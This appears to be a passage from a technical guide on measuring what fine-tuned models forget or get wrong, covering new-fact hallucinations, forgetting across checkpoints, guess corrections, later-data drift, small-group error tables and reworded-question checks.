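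The mixture of facts in the training data matters as well as the total. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about invented people. When every training example about one attribute, such as university subject, was new, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Keeping some known examples of the same kind made the decline much more gradual, and adding a few known facts near the end of training also helped. A team teaching a model new drug names should therefore include drugs the model already knows, not just known facts in general.

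None of these experiments measured how confident the new errors were, and they all used unusually high concentrations of new facts. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question. After ordinary instruction tuning, forgetting was low to moderate, but higher on questions about culture and general knowledge. Performance on mathematics often improved.

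Multiple-choice tests exaggerate these changes because some right answers are lucky guesses. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, Harmon and colleagues' formula attributes

(0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 0.02

or two points of the apparent forgetting to guesses. The correction should matter less for confident answers, which are less likely to be guesses.

A model can also learn right answers and then lose them during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that some models answered up to 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly at some point in training but incorrectly at the end. A team should therefore save several versions during training and compare each with the old model on data outside the final test set.

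### Later data, small groups and new wordings

A test set from the same months as the training data can't show how long an improvement lasts. Li and colleagues' film-review network lost almost 16 points of accuracy on reviews collected two years later. The team should hold out the most recent weeks of labelled data for testing, or redo the paired table a few months later.

The repeat test needs fewer labels than the first. The team can run both models on the new inputs and skip labelling those where both models' confidence is below the threshold, or where both are above it and their answers agree. On the skipped inputs, either both models make a confident error or neither does, whatever the correct label is. In the invented example, between 255 and 315 of the 1,000 photographs would need labels. Those labels are enough to tell which model makes fewer confident errors, but not how many such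 errors the models share. To estimate the shared errors, the team also has to label a random sample of the inputs where both models confidently agree.

If the new model makes unfamiliar mistakes on the later data, the team needs recent examples of them. If accuracy hasn't dropped but the model is now overconfident, recalibrating it on recent labels may be enough. If the old model does better on the later data, the team should go back to using it while they find out what changed.

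Small groups need their own tables because they barely affect the overall count. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 photographs come from one clinic, and that fine-tuning created six confident errors among them and removed none. The total changes by only six, but the model is now confidently wrong on at least 30% of that clinic's photographs. If the two models were equally good there, the probability that all six changes would be new errors is 1 in 64. With fewer than five changes, no result can reach the usual 5% level. A team that checks 20 groups may also find one result at that level by chance, so it should label more photographs from the clinic before drawing a conclusion, and use the old model there until then.

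Rare classes deserve particular attention. When Benkert and colleagues made some classes scarce in training but common in the test set, the negative flip rate rose as they added labels, whereas it fell when the classes were balanced.

For a language model, the team should also reword the questions whose answers fine-tuning corrected and ask them again. The team can use a procedure that Becker and colleagues use to choose training data. They write five differently worded questions about a claim and sample two answers to each. They count the claim as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. A team that needs reliable answers could set a stricter standard, such as a right answer to all five.

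If the model is right only in the original wording, it has probably memorised the sentence, and the team should train it on several wordings of each fact and test it on others. The team should also test similar facts that the old model knew, such as facts about nearby or similarly named towns after teaching the model about a new town. If the model now gets those wrong, the team can train again with a penalty for moving away from the old answers, or keep the old model and supply the new facts in the prompt.
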